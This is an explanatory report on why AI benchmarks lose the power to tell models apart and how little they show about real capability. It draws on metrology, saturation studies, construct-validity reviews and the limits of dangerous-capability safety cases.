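# Measurement standards for AI capabilities: why benchmarks lag and what measurement bodies can do

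## Benchmarks, capabilities and what a measurement standard is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A typical one contains a few hundred exam questions or programming problems for a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply), and the score is the share of right answers. Each question or task is called an item. Such tests are much older than chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US national measurement institute, traces its AI evaluations back to the fingerprint-matching systems of the late 1960s.

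Benchmark scores are now used well outside research, in release criteria, marketing, procurement guidelines and policy debates, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Developers also use tests to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised extra safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that better measurement would let them work with smaller safety margins. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluations measure real ability, that their results hold outside the test, and that others can reproduce them, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The International Network, as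 it is usually known, brings together government institutes from its ten members.

These users need different things from a score. A company buying a system to answer customers' letters mostly cares how it will behave in ordinary use. Someone checking whether a model has crossed a threshold for cyberattack capability needs to know the most it can do, so a score that is too low is dangerous.

### From an item to a score

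An easy benchmark item might ask what a coat costs after a shop cuts its £100 price by 20 per cent and then raises the new price by 20 per cent. The options are A £100, B £96, C £104 and D £80, and the benchmark's answer key contains the letter B.

The test harness, the software around the model during a test, first turns this item into a prompt. It puts the question into a template, adds an instruction such as "reply with one letter", and may include a few solved examples before the question. It then sends the prompt to the model with settings for temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word), reasoning effort (how much working the model does before it answers) and maximum length. For harder items, the harness may also supply tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. The International Network warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially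 different capabilities, for instance because they allow it less text or run it at lower numerical precision.

Suppose the model works the sum correctly and ends its reply with "the coat costs £96". A grader that searches for an answer letter finds none and records a zero, even though the model solved the problem. The final percentage doesn't reveal this error, so somebody has to read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did while working on the item. Where an item has no fixed answer, as with an essay, a second language model often grades the response against a written rubric. The International Network advises evaluators to check that grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

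Because chance enters the output, evaluators often run each item several times. If sᵢ is the result on item i, a benchmark of n items reports the average:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The formula does not specify how to combine several tries at one item into a single sᵢ. Here is an invented benchmark of four items with five tries at each.

| Rule for one item | Item 1: 5 of 5 right | Item 2: 3 of 5 right | Item 3: 1 of 5 right | Item 4: 0 of 5 right | Score |
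|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tries that are right | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 45% |
| At least one try is right ("pass@5") | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Most tries are right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Every try is right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The same twenty transcripts score between 25 and 75 per cent depending on which of the four rules is used, and all four rules are defensible. Counting an item as solved after one success makes sense for a programmer who can run each attempt and discard the failures, but much less sense for a patient who gets one answer and cannot check it.

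### Capability and performance

All of this yields a performance, which is what a system did in one test. A capability is what the system could do under good conditions. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition by Harding and Sharadin on which a model has a capability if, in appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The quotation marks are sensible because nobody can directly observe whether a model is trying. The success must also not be a coincidence, which rules out luck and memorised answers.

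Cognitive scientists have drawn a similar distinction between competence and performance since the 1960s. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. A model can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. For example, a base model, which has not had the later training that teaches models to follow instructions, may be unable to reply in the format a test demands but still give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this case for a test of whether the model can keep track of other people's mistaken beliefs.

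Failure on a task is weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, while success seems to be stronger evidence that it has one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a completed task as a lower bound on what the system can do. That seems right for a feat like breaking into a test computer, where one success shows that the system can do it. It is less reliable for exam questions, because the model may have met the answer in its training data (contamination), in which case success shows recall. Even a sound lower bound covers only tasks of the same sort. A model that gets 60 per cent of a set of cybersecurity questions right will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but its score indicates how it would do against a company's real network only if the questions are a good proxy for that task.

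Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, write down the assumption that hides inside the averaging itself. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinees, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error must average zero and have no correlation with ability. If so, more testing brings the average closer to the truth. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this rule, because wording, settings and context push their results in a consistent direction. A more honest equation for item i is

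φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s is the shift from the way the item is phrased, r the shift from settings such as temperature, and g the shift from surrounding text. Suppose a model's true average is 0.70, an ill-fitting prompt template costs it 0.08 and a tight setting costs another 0.05. Ten thousand runs will then converge, very precisely, on 0.57. Benchmark authors also tend to write just one phrasing of each question, so repeated runs never show how far another wording would have moved the result.

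A test score can misrepresent a system's capability in three ways. First, the test may be too easy. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that two systems that both score 99 per cent may differ a good deal in ability if the items cannot separate strong performers, a problem known as saturation. Second, the test may measure something other than the ability it is meant to measure. That ability is the test's construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. The standard example, which Keller, Steed and Bergman give in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, is a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. They write for CAISI, NIST's AI testing and standards centre, which has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Third, the test conditions may hide what the system can do. Evaluators use the term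 elicitation for the work of getting a model to show its best performance.

These faults distort scores in different ways, so no single correction factor will fix a published score. Saturation makes unequal systems look equal, a narrow test often overstates a model's ability, and poor elicitation understates it.

### What a laboratory has when it weighs something

Researchers in metrology, the science of measurement, have long worked to make one laboratory's numbers mean the same as another's. Weighing illustrates their tools well.

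The kilogram is a unit, an agreed amount of mass. To use it, somebody needs a measurement standard, which is an object or apparatus that embodies the unit, with a known value and a stated uncertainty (how far off that value might be). The entry for *measurement standard* in the international vocabulary of metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), gives the example of a one-kilogram mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms, or three parts in a billion.

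Calibration compares an instrument with such a standard to find out how far its readings are off. NIST describes the usual sequence. An instrument company sends its own reference to NIST and gets it back with a report on the result and its uncertainty. The company uses that reference to maintain a working standard, and uses the working standard to calibrate its customers' instruments. A reading on a customer's scale is then traceable: a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to the national standard. Every link adds some doubt. When the errors are independent, their squares add, so links that contribute 3, 50 and 500 micrograms give

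√(3² + 50² + 500²) ≈ 503 micrograms

and nearly all of that comes from the last link. Possolo, Bruce and Watters, in *Metrological Traceability*, stress that traceability alone does not make a result fit for its purpose, because the uncertainty must also be small enough for the job. Half a milligram is nothing to a baker and hopeless for a drug that doctors prescribe in micrograms.

Chemists check their measurements with reference materials, which are uniform, stable samples with a known property. NIST, for example, sells a lead solution with a certificate that gives its lead content. A laboratory measures the sample and checks whether it gets the certified value. In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results, which can expose an error that no single laboratory would notice alone. Accreditation is a formal finding by an authoritative body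 that a laboratory is competent at particular tasks.

AI testing has some of this. Benchmarks give laboratories common things to measure, and government institutes have begun to compare their results. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. There are also methods for stating uncertainty, and NIST researchers have tried theirs on 22 models and three well-known benchmarks. But Keller and colleagues observe that some presentations of results leave out error bars.

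AI benchmarks fall short of measurement standards mainly because they have no reference value, since there is no unit of reasoning or of hacking skill. Per cent correct is not such a unit, because 60 per cent on one benchmark and 60 per cent on another may reflect quite different levels of ability. NIST wrote in 2021 that it did not believe a single meaningful measure for all of AI was possible, so any unit that does emerge will probably apply to one ability in one kind of setting. Without a reference value, evaluators have nothing to calibrate a benchmark against and nothing to trace its results back to.

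The closest thing to a reference material in current practice is a sanity check. The International Network tells evaluators to compare a small trial run with the developer's published score or other published results, and to investigate large discrepancies. This will catch a broken set-up, but a developer's score comes from the developer's own harness and lacks the certified value and stated uncertainty of a reference material. More fundamentally, public benchmarks are poor reference materials because they are not stable. Once the items leak into training data, the same test is easier for the next model. Accreditation could still attest to a laboratory's procedures, but it could not show that the laboratory's scores are correct while there is no accepted value to check them against.

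English uses "standard" for two things that French, as JCGM notes, keeps apart. An *étalon* is a measurement standard, a reference with a value, while a *norme* is a written standard, an agreed document on how to do something. Nearly everything that governments have so far produced for AI evaluation is of the second kind. The draft that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 is voluntary guidance on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks, and the International Network's document builds on it. Evaluators who follow these documents will keep better records and make fewer mistakes. But two laboratories could both comply and still report 58 and 71 per cent for the same model, and neither document contains a reference value they could use to find out whose result is wrong.

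### Two proposals for a science of AI measurement

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building the missing theory in layers. The bottom layer is chips and power supply, where ordinary instruments already give traceable readings. Above it are the operating software, the model's internal numbers, its behaviour on tasks, and finally what emerges in context, such as cooperation among several systems. The higher layers rely more on inference and less on direct measurement. In Perrier's terms, a benchmark score is an indication, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer, and the capability is an outcome that must be inferred from it with a statistical model. A leaderboard supports only a ranking of models, not a measure of how much better one is than the next. Even a single ranking may not be possible if one model is better at coding and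 another at translation. The proposal is an outline, without data or a finished scale. Its most practical requirement is that anyone who reports a measurement state what they measured and what kind of scale they used.

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from fields such as car safety and medicine: metrics must track performance in real use, people must keep refining them, and somebody must fund the bodies that do the testing. When thermometers gave different readings, their makers moved towards more reliable liquids, and the effort to calibrate them taught scientists more about temperature itself. European regulators widened the definition of a crashworthy car to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is weaker for general-purpose models, which have no fixed use, so it is hard to say what a test should target. They suggest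 starting with high-risk settings such as medicine and law. They also acknowledge that testing is expensive. In 2022 a single run of HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmarks, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for the open ones. Older language tests had run on a laptop within a few hours.

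## How benchmarks lose the power to tell models apart

MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is a clear case of saturation. When the collection it comes from appeared in 2021, the best model solved 6.9 per cent. On a recent leaderboard, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent, a difference of five problems between first and fifth place.

Those figures come from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a systematic study of saturation by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026). They had 23 researchers record the age, size, format, origin and top scores of 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that large developers use in their own reports. They then calculated how saturated each benchmark was and looked for properties associated with saturation.

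### A formula for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. They call it stagnation if the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum. Stagnation can happen because today's models all lack the same ability, or because the test is noisy or has faulty items. A new type of model may spread the scores out again.

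Their calculation starts with sampling error. A model that gets a share s of n items right would get a slightly different share on another set of similar items, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that difference:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

In ordinary statistics α is 1. Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5, which makes a test of 400 items count as if it had only 20. They chose this because their benchmarks run from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the huge ones would look unsaturated almost whatever their scores. The next step divides the gap between the best model and the fifth best by the error of that gap:

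R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α )

The saturation index turns this ratio into a number between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

If the gap is much smaller than the error, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. An index of 0.9 or more is "very high", 0.7 to 0.9 is "high", 0.3 to 0.7 is "moderate" and 0.01 to 0.3 is "low".

Suppose the best model scores 95 per cent on a 400-item test and the fifth best scores 92 per cent. The result depends heavily on α.

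| α | 400 items count as | Error of the 3-point gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7.8 points | 0.39 | 0.86 | High |
| 1 | 400 | 1.7 points | 1.72 | 0.05 | Low |

The same test, taken by the same models, can therefore be rated highly saturated or hardly saturated. This happens with real scores too. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92 in the study, but with α = 1 its scores would give about 0.14, which is "low". Akhtar and colleagues checked this sensitivity and found that only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3 per cent) keep the same label when α goes from 0.5 to 1. The order of the benchmarks changes much less (the rank correlation is 0.92). So the index is reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but poor for deciding whether a particular benchmark has passed a threshold.

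The labels also fit badly with the usual test of whether two scores differ, which requires R to be above 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. R is only 1.72 in the last row of the table, so an index can be labelled "low" even when this test does not separate the first and fifth models. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions, shows the opposite problem. Its top five models were spread over 11.4 points, yet R was only 1.23. With α = 1, R would be almost 9, and the best model would be clearly ahead of the fifth. Setting α to 0.5 seems to greatly exaggerate the noise on large tests.

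The formula also does not account for the highest achievable score. It measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so it cannot distinguish saturation, where models are near that limit, from stagnation, where they have stopped improving below it. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79 per cent.

### What the 60 benchmarks show

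Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, including 14 at 0.9 or more. That count includes stagnant benchmarks like LiveBench, and a higher α can only lower it. It still seems safe to say that many widely used tests no longer separate the leading models well.

Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated. The share with a high saturation index rises from 42.9 per cent among those released in the past two years to 54.5 per cent among those more than five years old, but the trend is not statistically significant. Age does have a fairly consistent effect in a regression that includes all the recorded properties. The 42.9 per cent figure means that many benchmarks lose their ability to rank the leading models within two years of release.

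Larger tests had lower saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues treat size as one of the two best predictors. This is partly because the formula for S includes the number of items, so a larger test gets a lower index even if its scores are identical. In the example above, going from 400 items to 6,400 without changing either score would double R and lower S from 0.86 to 0.55. More items do reduce sampling error, but the study can't show how much larger tests help beyond that.

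Several popular design choices made no clear difference to saturation. Tests that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests appeared less saturated than English-only tests, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts held up better than others of similar age, although here too the effect of age is hard to separate from the effect of how the test was built.

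The study found no evidence that keeping test items private prevents saturation, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private, so it could easily have missed a large effect. If two of the four were saturated, for instance, the true rate among private benchmarks could lie anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. Four benchmarks are far too few to establish the study's claim that privacy does not prevent saturation.

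A more direct check comes from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On Tier 4, the hardest level, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 per cent of the problems that OpenAI could see and 50 per cent of those it could not. The two groups may differ in difficulty, but leaked answers would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see. Later models solved nearly all of Tier 4. Keeping problems secret can protect a test against contamination, but the test can still become too easy as models get better at mathematics.

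### How quickly recent tests were overtaken

FrontierMath lost much of its power to tell models apart in less than a year. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on Tier 4 in early 2026, and that its successor, Claude Fable 5, had reached 88 per cent on a revised version by June. In September, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 98 per cent. It described both Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle environments, as saturated, though ARC-AGI-3 scores vary a lot with the test harness.

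Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. The best model scored 8.3 per cent at its launch in early 2025, and its creators thought models might pass 50 per cent by the end of that year. But the record was still 48.4 per cent on 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), which puts human experts at around 90 per cent in their own fields. By August 2026 the record was 55.5 per cent and the runner-up had 54.9 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. That gap is well within sampling error, so the test may be losing its ability to rank the top two models while both are still far below the ceiling. The leading models began below 10 per cent on both this exam and FrontierMath's Tier 4, which suggests that a low starting score is a poor guide to how long a test will last.

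GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was one of the more durable tests. It came out in late 2023, and Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues in its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that models only really saturated it two years later. He attributes this to the effort that went into making the test. Experts reviewed every question and tried questions from outside their own fields, to check that, for example, a chemistry question was hard for a physicist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

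Once a test is saturated, the leading developers often stop reporting it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for MATH-500 or for MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, in the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Indian models have their strongest results on these tests, so smaller developers lose a common point of comparison with the leaders. A missing score doesn't prove that a test is saturated, because developers may also leave out a score if the test is expensive to run or the result would look bad.

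### Why replacements are slow and expensive

Someone has to write the new items, check that each has a right answer, and confirm that they are hard for the right reasons. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates the cost of this work for OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Assuming 30 tasks per occupation and five 109-minute reviews per task, the total is about 12,000 hours of professional work, or $566,296 at ordinary wages. The estimate is rough and probably too low. The same paper describes a set of questions generated with AI for less than $1,000, but notes that GDPval may still be the better test because of its data quality.

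The main constraint on harder tests may be finding suitable problems rather than money. Burnham says this is the bottleneck for another Epoch AI benchmark, which consists of unsolved mathematics problems. Each problem must be interesting and have a solution that a computer can check, and AI systems are not very good at suggesting candidates. Burnham reviews every candidate himself.

Models keep improving while a benchmark is being built. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, designed MirrorCode to be very hard. A model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and observed behaviour, without seeing the source code. Even so, models could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. In June 2026 the best model solved 56 per cent of the tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the benchmark could still register improvement. But a single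 run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. At that price, running a hundred such tasks once each would cost $260,000.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn these difficulties into an economic model. They treat a benchmark's validity, B, as a stock that progress and exposure run down and that only new investment can restore. By validity they mostly mean the power to separate leading models, which is narrower than construct validity. A model's score s equals its true quality q, plus a systematic bias ξ, plus random noise ε that grows as B falls:

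s = q + ξ + ε / B

Each item j adds to B according to its weight ω, how close its difficulty θ is to the ability c of the leading models, and how little exposure z it has had through leaks or deliberate training for the test:

B = Σ ωⱼ · φ(θⱼ − c) · (1 − zⱼ)

The function φ peaks at zero. An item that every leading model solves adds almost nothing, and neither does one that they all fail.

A benchmark can lose the power to tell models apart quickly. For example, suppose it has four items of equal weight with difficulties 1, 2, 3 and 4, no leaks, and a bell curve for φ, so that φ(x) = exp(−x²/2). When the leading models' ability is 2, B is about 2.35. At an ability of 4, B is 1.75, and more than half of that comes from the hardest item. At 6, B is only 0.15, and the noise in the scores is 16 times what it was at the start. Keeping every item secret would have made no difference, because secrecy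 limits z but doesn't affect c.

Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that the cost of writing an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because few people combine deep expertise with an understanding of how AI systems fail. A benchmark's maker also gets only part of the benefit, since regulators, customers and rival researchers all use the results. A maker who captures a fifth of the benefit will spend another dollar only if it creates at least five dollars of total value. Private makers will therefore invest too little, so Esposito and Zhang conclude that governments should help fund benchmarks. They also recommend keeping items secret while they are in use, but publishing how items are made, who writes them and when they are retired.

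The argument about incentives is convincing and fairly standard for public goods. The assumption that the cost of a good item accelerates as models improve is weaker. Esposito and Zhang support it with pay data from micro1, a company that supplies expert workers to AI developers, where the wage premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This shows that skilled evaluators are scarce, but not that costs accelerate. Hard items also don't always have to be written by experts. MirrorCode gets harder if its makers choose a larger program, and unsolved problems in mathematics are already hard. Adamczewski adds that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so willingness to pay may keep up with the cost.

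### Why a ceiling matters most for safety

A company choosing between two models that both score 99 per cent can try them on its own work. Safety decisions are harder, because they often depend on showing what a model cannot do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes two premises behind many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The first is that a model probably can't cause harm with a dangerous ability it doesn't show in tests. The second is that weaker forms of the ability will show up in tests before the dangerous form does.

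If a model cannot carry out a simplified version of a cyberattack despite good elicitation, it probably cannot carry out the real one, so the failure puts an upper bound on its ability. Once the model passes the simplified version every time, the test no longer provides that bound. The model scores 100 per cent whether the real attack is only slightly harder or far beyond its ability.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its production safeguards off, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench can therefore no longer show how much further the ability extends. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for Sol, which leaves room to measure improvement. That score is only limited reassurance, though, because an attacker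 may need just one success. OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months, in case the older ones were in Astra's training data.

Biology tests ran into this problem earlier. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post about the models of 2025, discusses OpenAI's o3. OpenAI noted that one biological test was approaching saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the others, yet OpenAI did not explain why it believed the model lacked dangerous biological abilities. Such high scores can't support a claim that a model is safe, though they don't prove that it is dangerous either, since the tests may leave out important steps such as laboratory work. The developer should either assume that the model has dangerous abilities and apply the safeguards, or produce other evidence that it doesn't.

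### Solved tasks and better tests

Saturation can also be good news. If a test has high construct validity and covers its subject well, scores near the ceiling may mean that models have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore regard saturation as neutral, and as a problem only where the scores do not reflect mastery. Burnham goes further and says that even a benchmark saturated on the day it comes out is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. Such a benchmark is useful for finding out what AI can do, but less so for someone who needed it to show that a model could not do something.

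A saturated test still has some uses. It can show that a new version of a model has become worse, or that a small, cheap model has caught up with last year's leaders. Transcripts may also reveal differences between models that no longer appear in the scores.

Test makers can separate the leading models again by adding more items or harder ones, and harder ones usually help more. Separating models that score 99.2 and 99.0 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence and ordinary sampling error, takes about 17,000 items. If harder items lowered the same two models' scores to 60 and 50 per cent, about 190 would be enough. Adding items is particularly expensive in tests of agents, which work through long tasks with tools. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that choosing items of medium difficulty can shrink such tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without changing the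 ranking, whereas question-and-answer tests can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200.

Harder items probably require a different kind of test. The traditional reasoning benchmark uses only text, takes an expert a few hours at most, is easy to grade, and contains problems that experts can solve. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends giving up at least one of these features. In one test that went beyond text, Epoch AI staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got around 40 per cent. Other options are very long projects, work that human judges grade as they would a colleague's, and problems that nobody has solved. All of these take more time or money than the traditional format.

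The other common proposal is to replace items regularly. Sarma and colleagues suggest monthly updates, items that a program generates during the test, and secret reserves of items, in a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction and review. Fresh items limit contamination, but they do not guarantee a spread of scores, as LiveBench's index of 0.99 shows. They also make progress over time harder to track. If a model scores 70 per cent in March and its successor scores 75 per cent on new questions in June, the successor may be better, or the June questions may be easier.

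## Test tasks and real work

A benchmark can separate models clearly and still measure the wrong thing. A spelling contest with very hard words, for example, would separate its contestants clearly, but not by how well they write. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The methods for checking it come from psychology, where researchers had to test traits they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

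### Construct validity in four steps

The first step is to name the ability, which is hard. *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, published in 2026 by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a workshop at the institute where participants showed how far they agreed with deliberately provocative claims. They had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system, or on whether AI systems can reason at all. Loose names can lead to what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are alike because they share a name. If a model's output looks like reasoning, readers may expect the model to succeed and fail where a person would.

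The second step is to define the ability narrowly enough to test. Where researchers disagree about a definition, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) suggests at least stating what the ability excludes. Reasoning, for instance, excludes repeating a memorised answer. The paper also recommends testing the parts of a compound ability separately. An agent that has to understand a request, make a plan and write a command in a strict format can fail at any of the three, and a single score won't show which.

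Third, a benchmark's items should be representative of all the items its makers could have written to test the ability. AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large numbers, where language models do worse. Items should also require as few other abilities as possible. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is meant to test reasoning but also requires reading and arithmetic. Its makers gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not count as failures of reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest building the calculator into the benchmark, because otherwise scores depend on whether the evaluator supplies one.

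The last step is to check the scores against something outside the test. They should agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity), and predict performance in real use (predictive validity). Discriminant validity is especially hard to show for AI, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Scores on a spelling test given to every model of the past five years would probably correlate well with skill at hacking. Agreement between a new benchmark's scores and those of older ones is therefore not very informative. Stronger evidence would be that, among models of similar general ability, those that score higher also do the work better.

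It is hard to infer how well AI does real work even from a carefully made benchmark such as GDPval, which tests tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, yet the economic effects of AI stayed muted. This is only weak evidence against GDPval, since companies take time to adopt even tools that work. The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether a client would accept AI's work, using freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

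Fable 5 is newer than GPT-5.2, so models did far worse on one sample of paid work than on another. Both results could be right, because the tests cover different trades and kinds of assignment. A claim that AI "matches professionals" means little unless it specifies the tasks.

### A claim that outruns its test

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) is a guide for officials who have to judge such claims. It separates a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, which it cannot. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. It gives officials three questions to ask: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the test support the claim?

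The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The guide accepts that GPQA is rigorous but objects to what people infer from it. Anthropic, for instance, has said that its Claude models show "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". The table below lists four claims that someone might base on a high score, from narrowest to broadest.

| Claim about the model | Support from a high GPQA score | Further evidence needed |
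|---|---|---|
| It picks the right answers to GPQA questions | Direct | Only a check for sampling error and leaked answers |
| It can answer graduate-level science questions | Good, if the items represent the subjects well | New questions, and questions without answer options |
| It reasons about science at graduate level | Weak | Problems that it cannot solve by recall or elimination |
| It can do a graduate student's research | Very little | Trials on actual research |

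The multiple-choice format is part of the problem. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 per cent of the questions and, on the rest, rules out two of the four options and guesses between the other two. It will score about 80 per cent (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). Ruling out bad options is a real skill, but researchers rarely get a list of four explanations that includes the true one.

Universities can use exams to select researchers because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who does well in a graduate physics exam has usually also learned to run an experiment and to notice when a result looks odd. Examiners have long experience of this link in people, but it may not hold for language models. Olawale Salaudeen, who co-wrote the guide, thinks it quite possible that the traits behind a model's behaviour differ greatly from human ones. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model that can solve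 a complex differential equation but answers that 2.11 is greater than 2.9.

A claim that goes beyond what its test shows may still be true. The three questions only help an official judge whether the evidence supports the claim. If it doesn't, the official should ask for better evidence rather than conclude that the model lacks the ability.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers follow steps like these. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded how each defined its construct, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

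Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query, while 28.5 per cent used only artificial ones, such as answering questions about what each speaker in an invented conversation believes. The makers of 12.3 per cent of benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets. Only 16 per cent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

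About half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Roughly a third of all the papers compared the benchmark with other tests of the same ability, and 31.2 per cent compared it with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison closest to the fourth step above.

These figures describe what papers report, which is not quite the same as validity. A benchmark may be sound even if its makers never explained why, and a paper may discuss validity without proving much. The coding also relied partly on judgement. For the 46 papers that two reviewers read, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Bean and colleagues also note that they left out tests that companies publish without peer review. The percentages may not apply to those tests, which include some of the most quoted benchmarks.

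The review ends with a checklist and eight recommendations: define the construct, measure nothing else, sample items representatively, disclose reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K. They conclude that it is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that its makers should have analysed models' errors and explained how such problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly. Error analysis is an easy way to test validity. If most wrong answers on a reasoning test come from misread instructions or badly formatted replies, the test is partly measuring something other than reasoning.

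### Where tests overstate ability

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would have. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help. Staff graded the results against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague.

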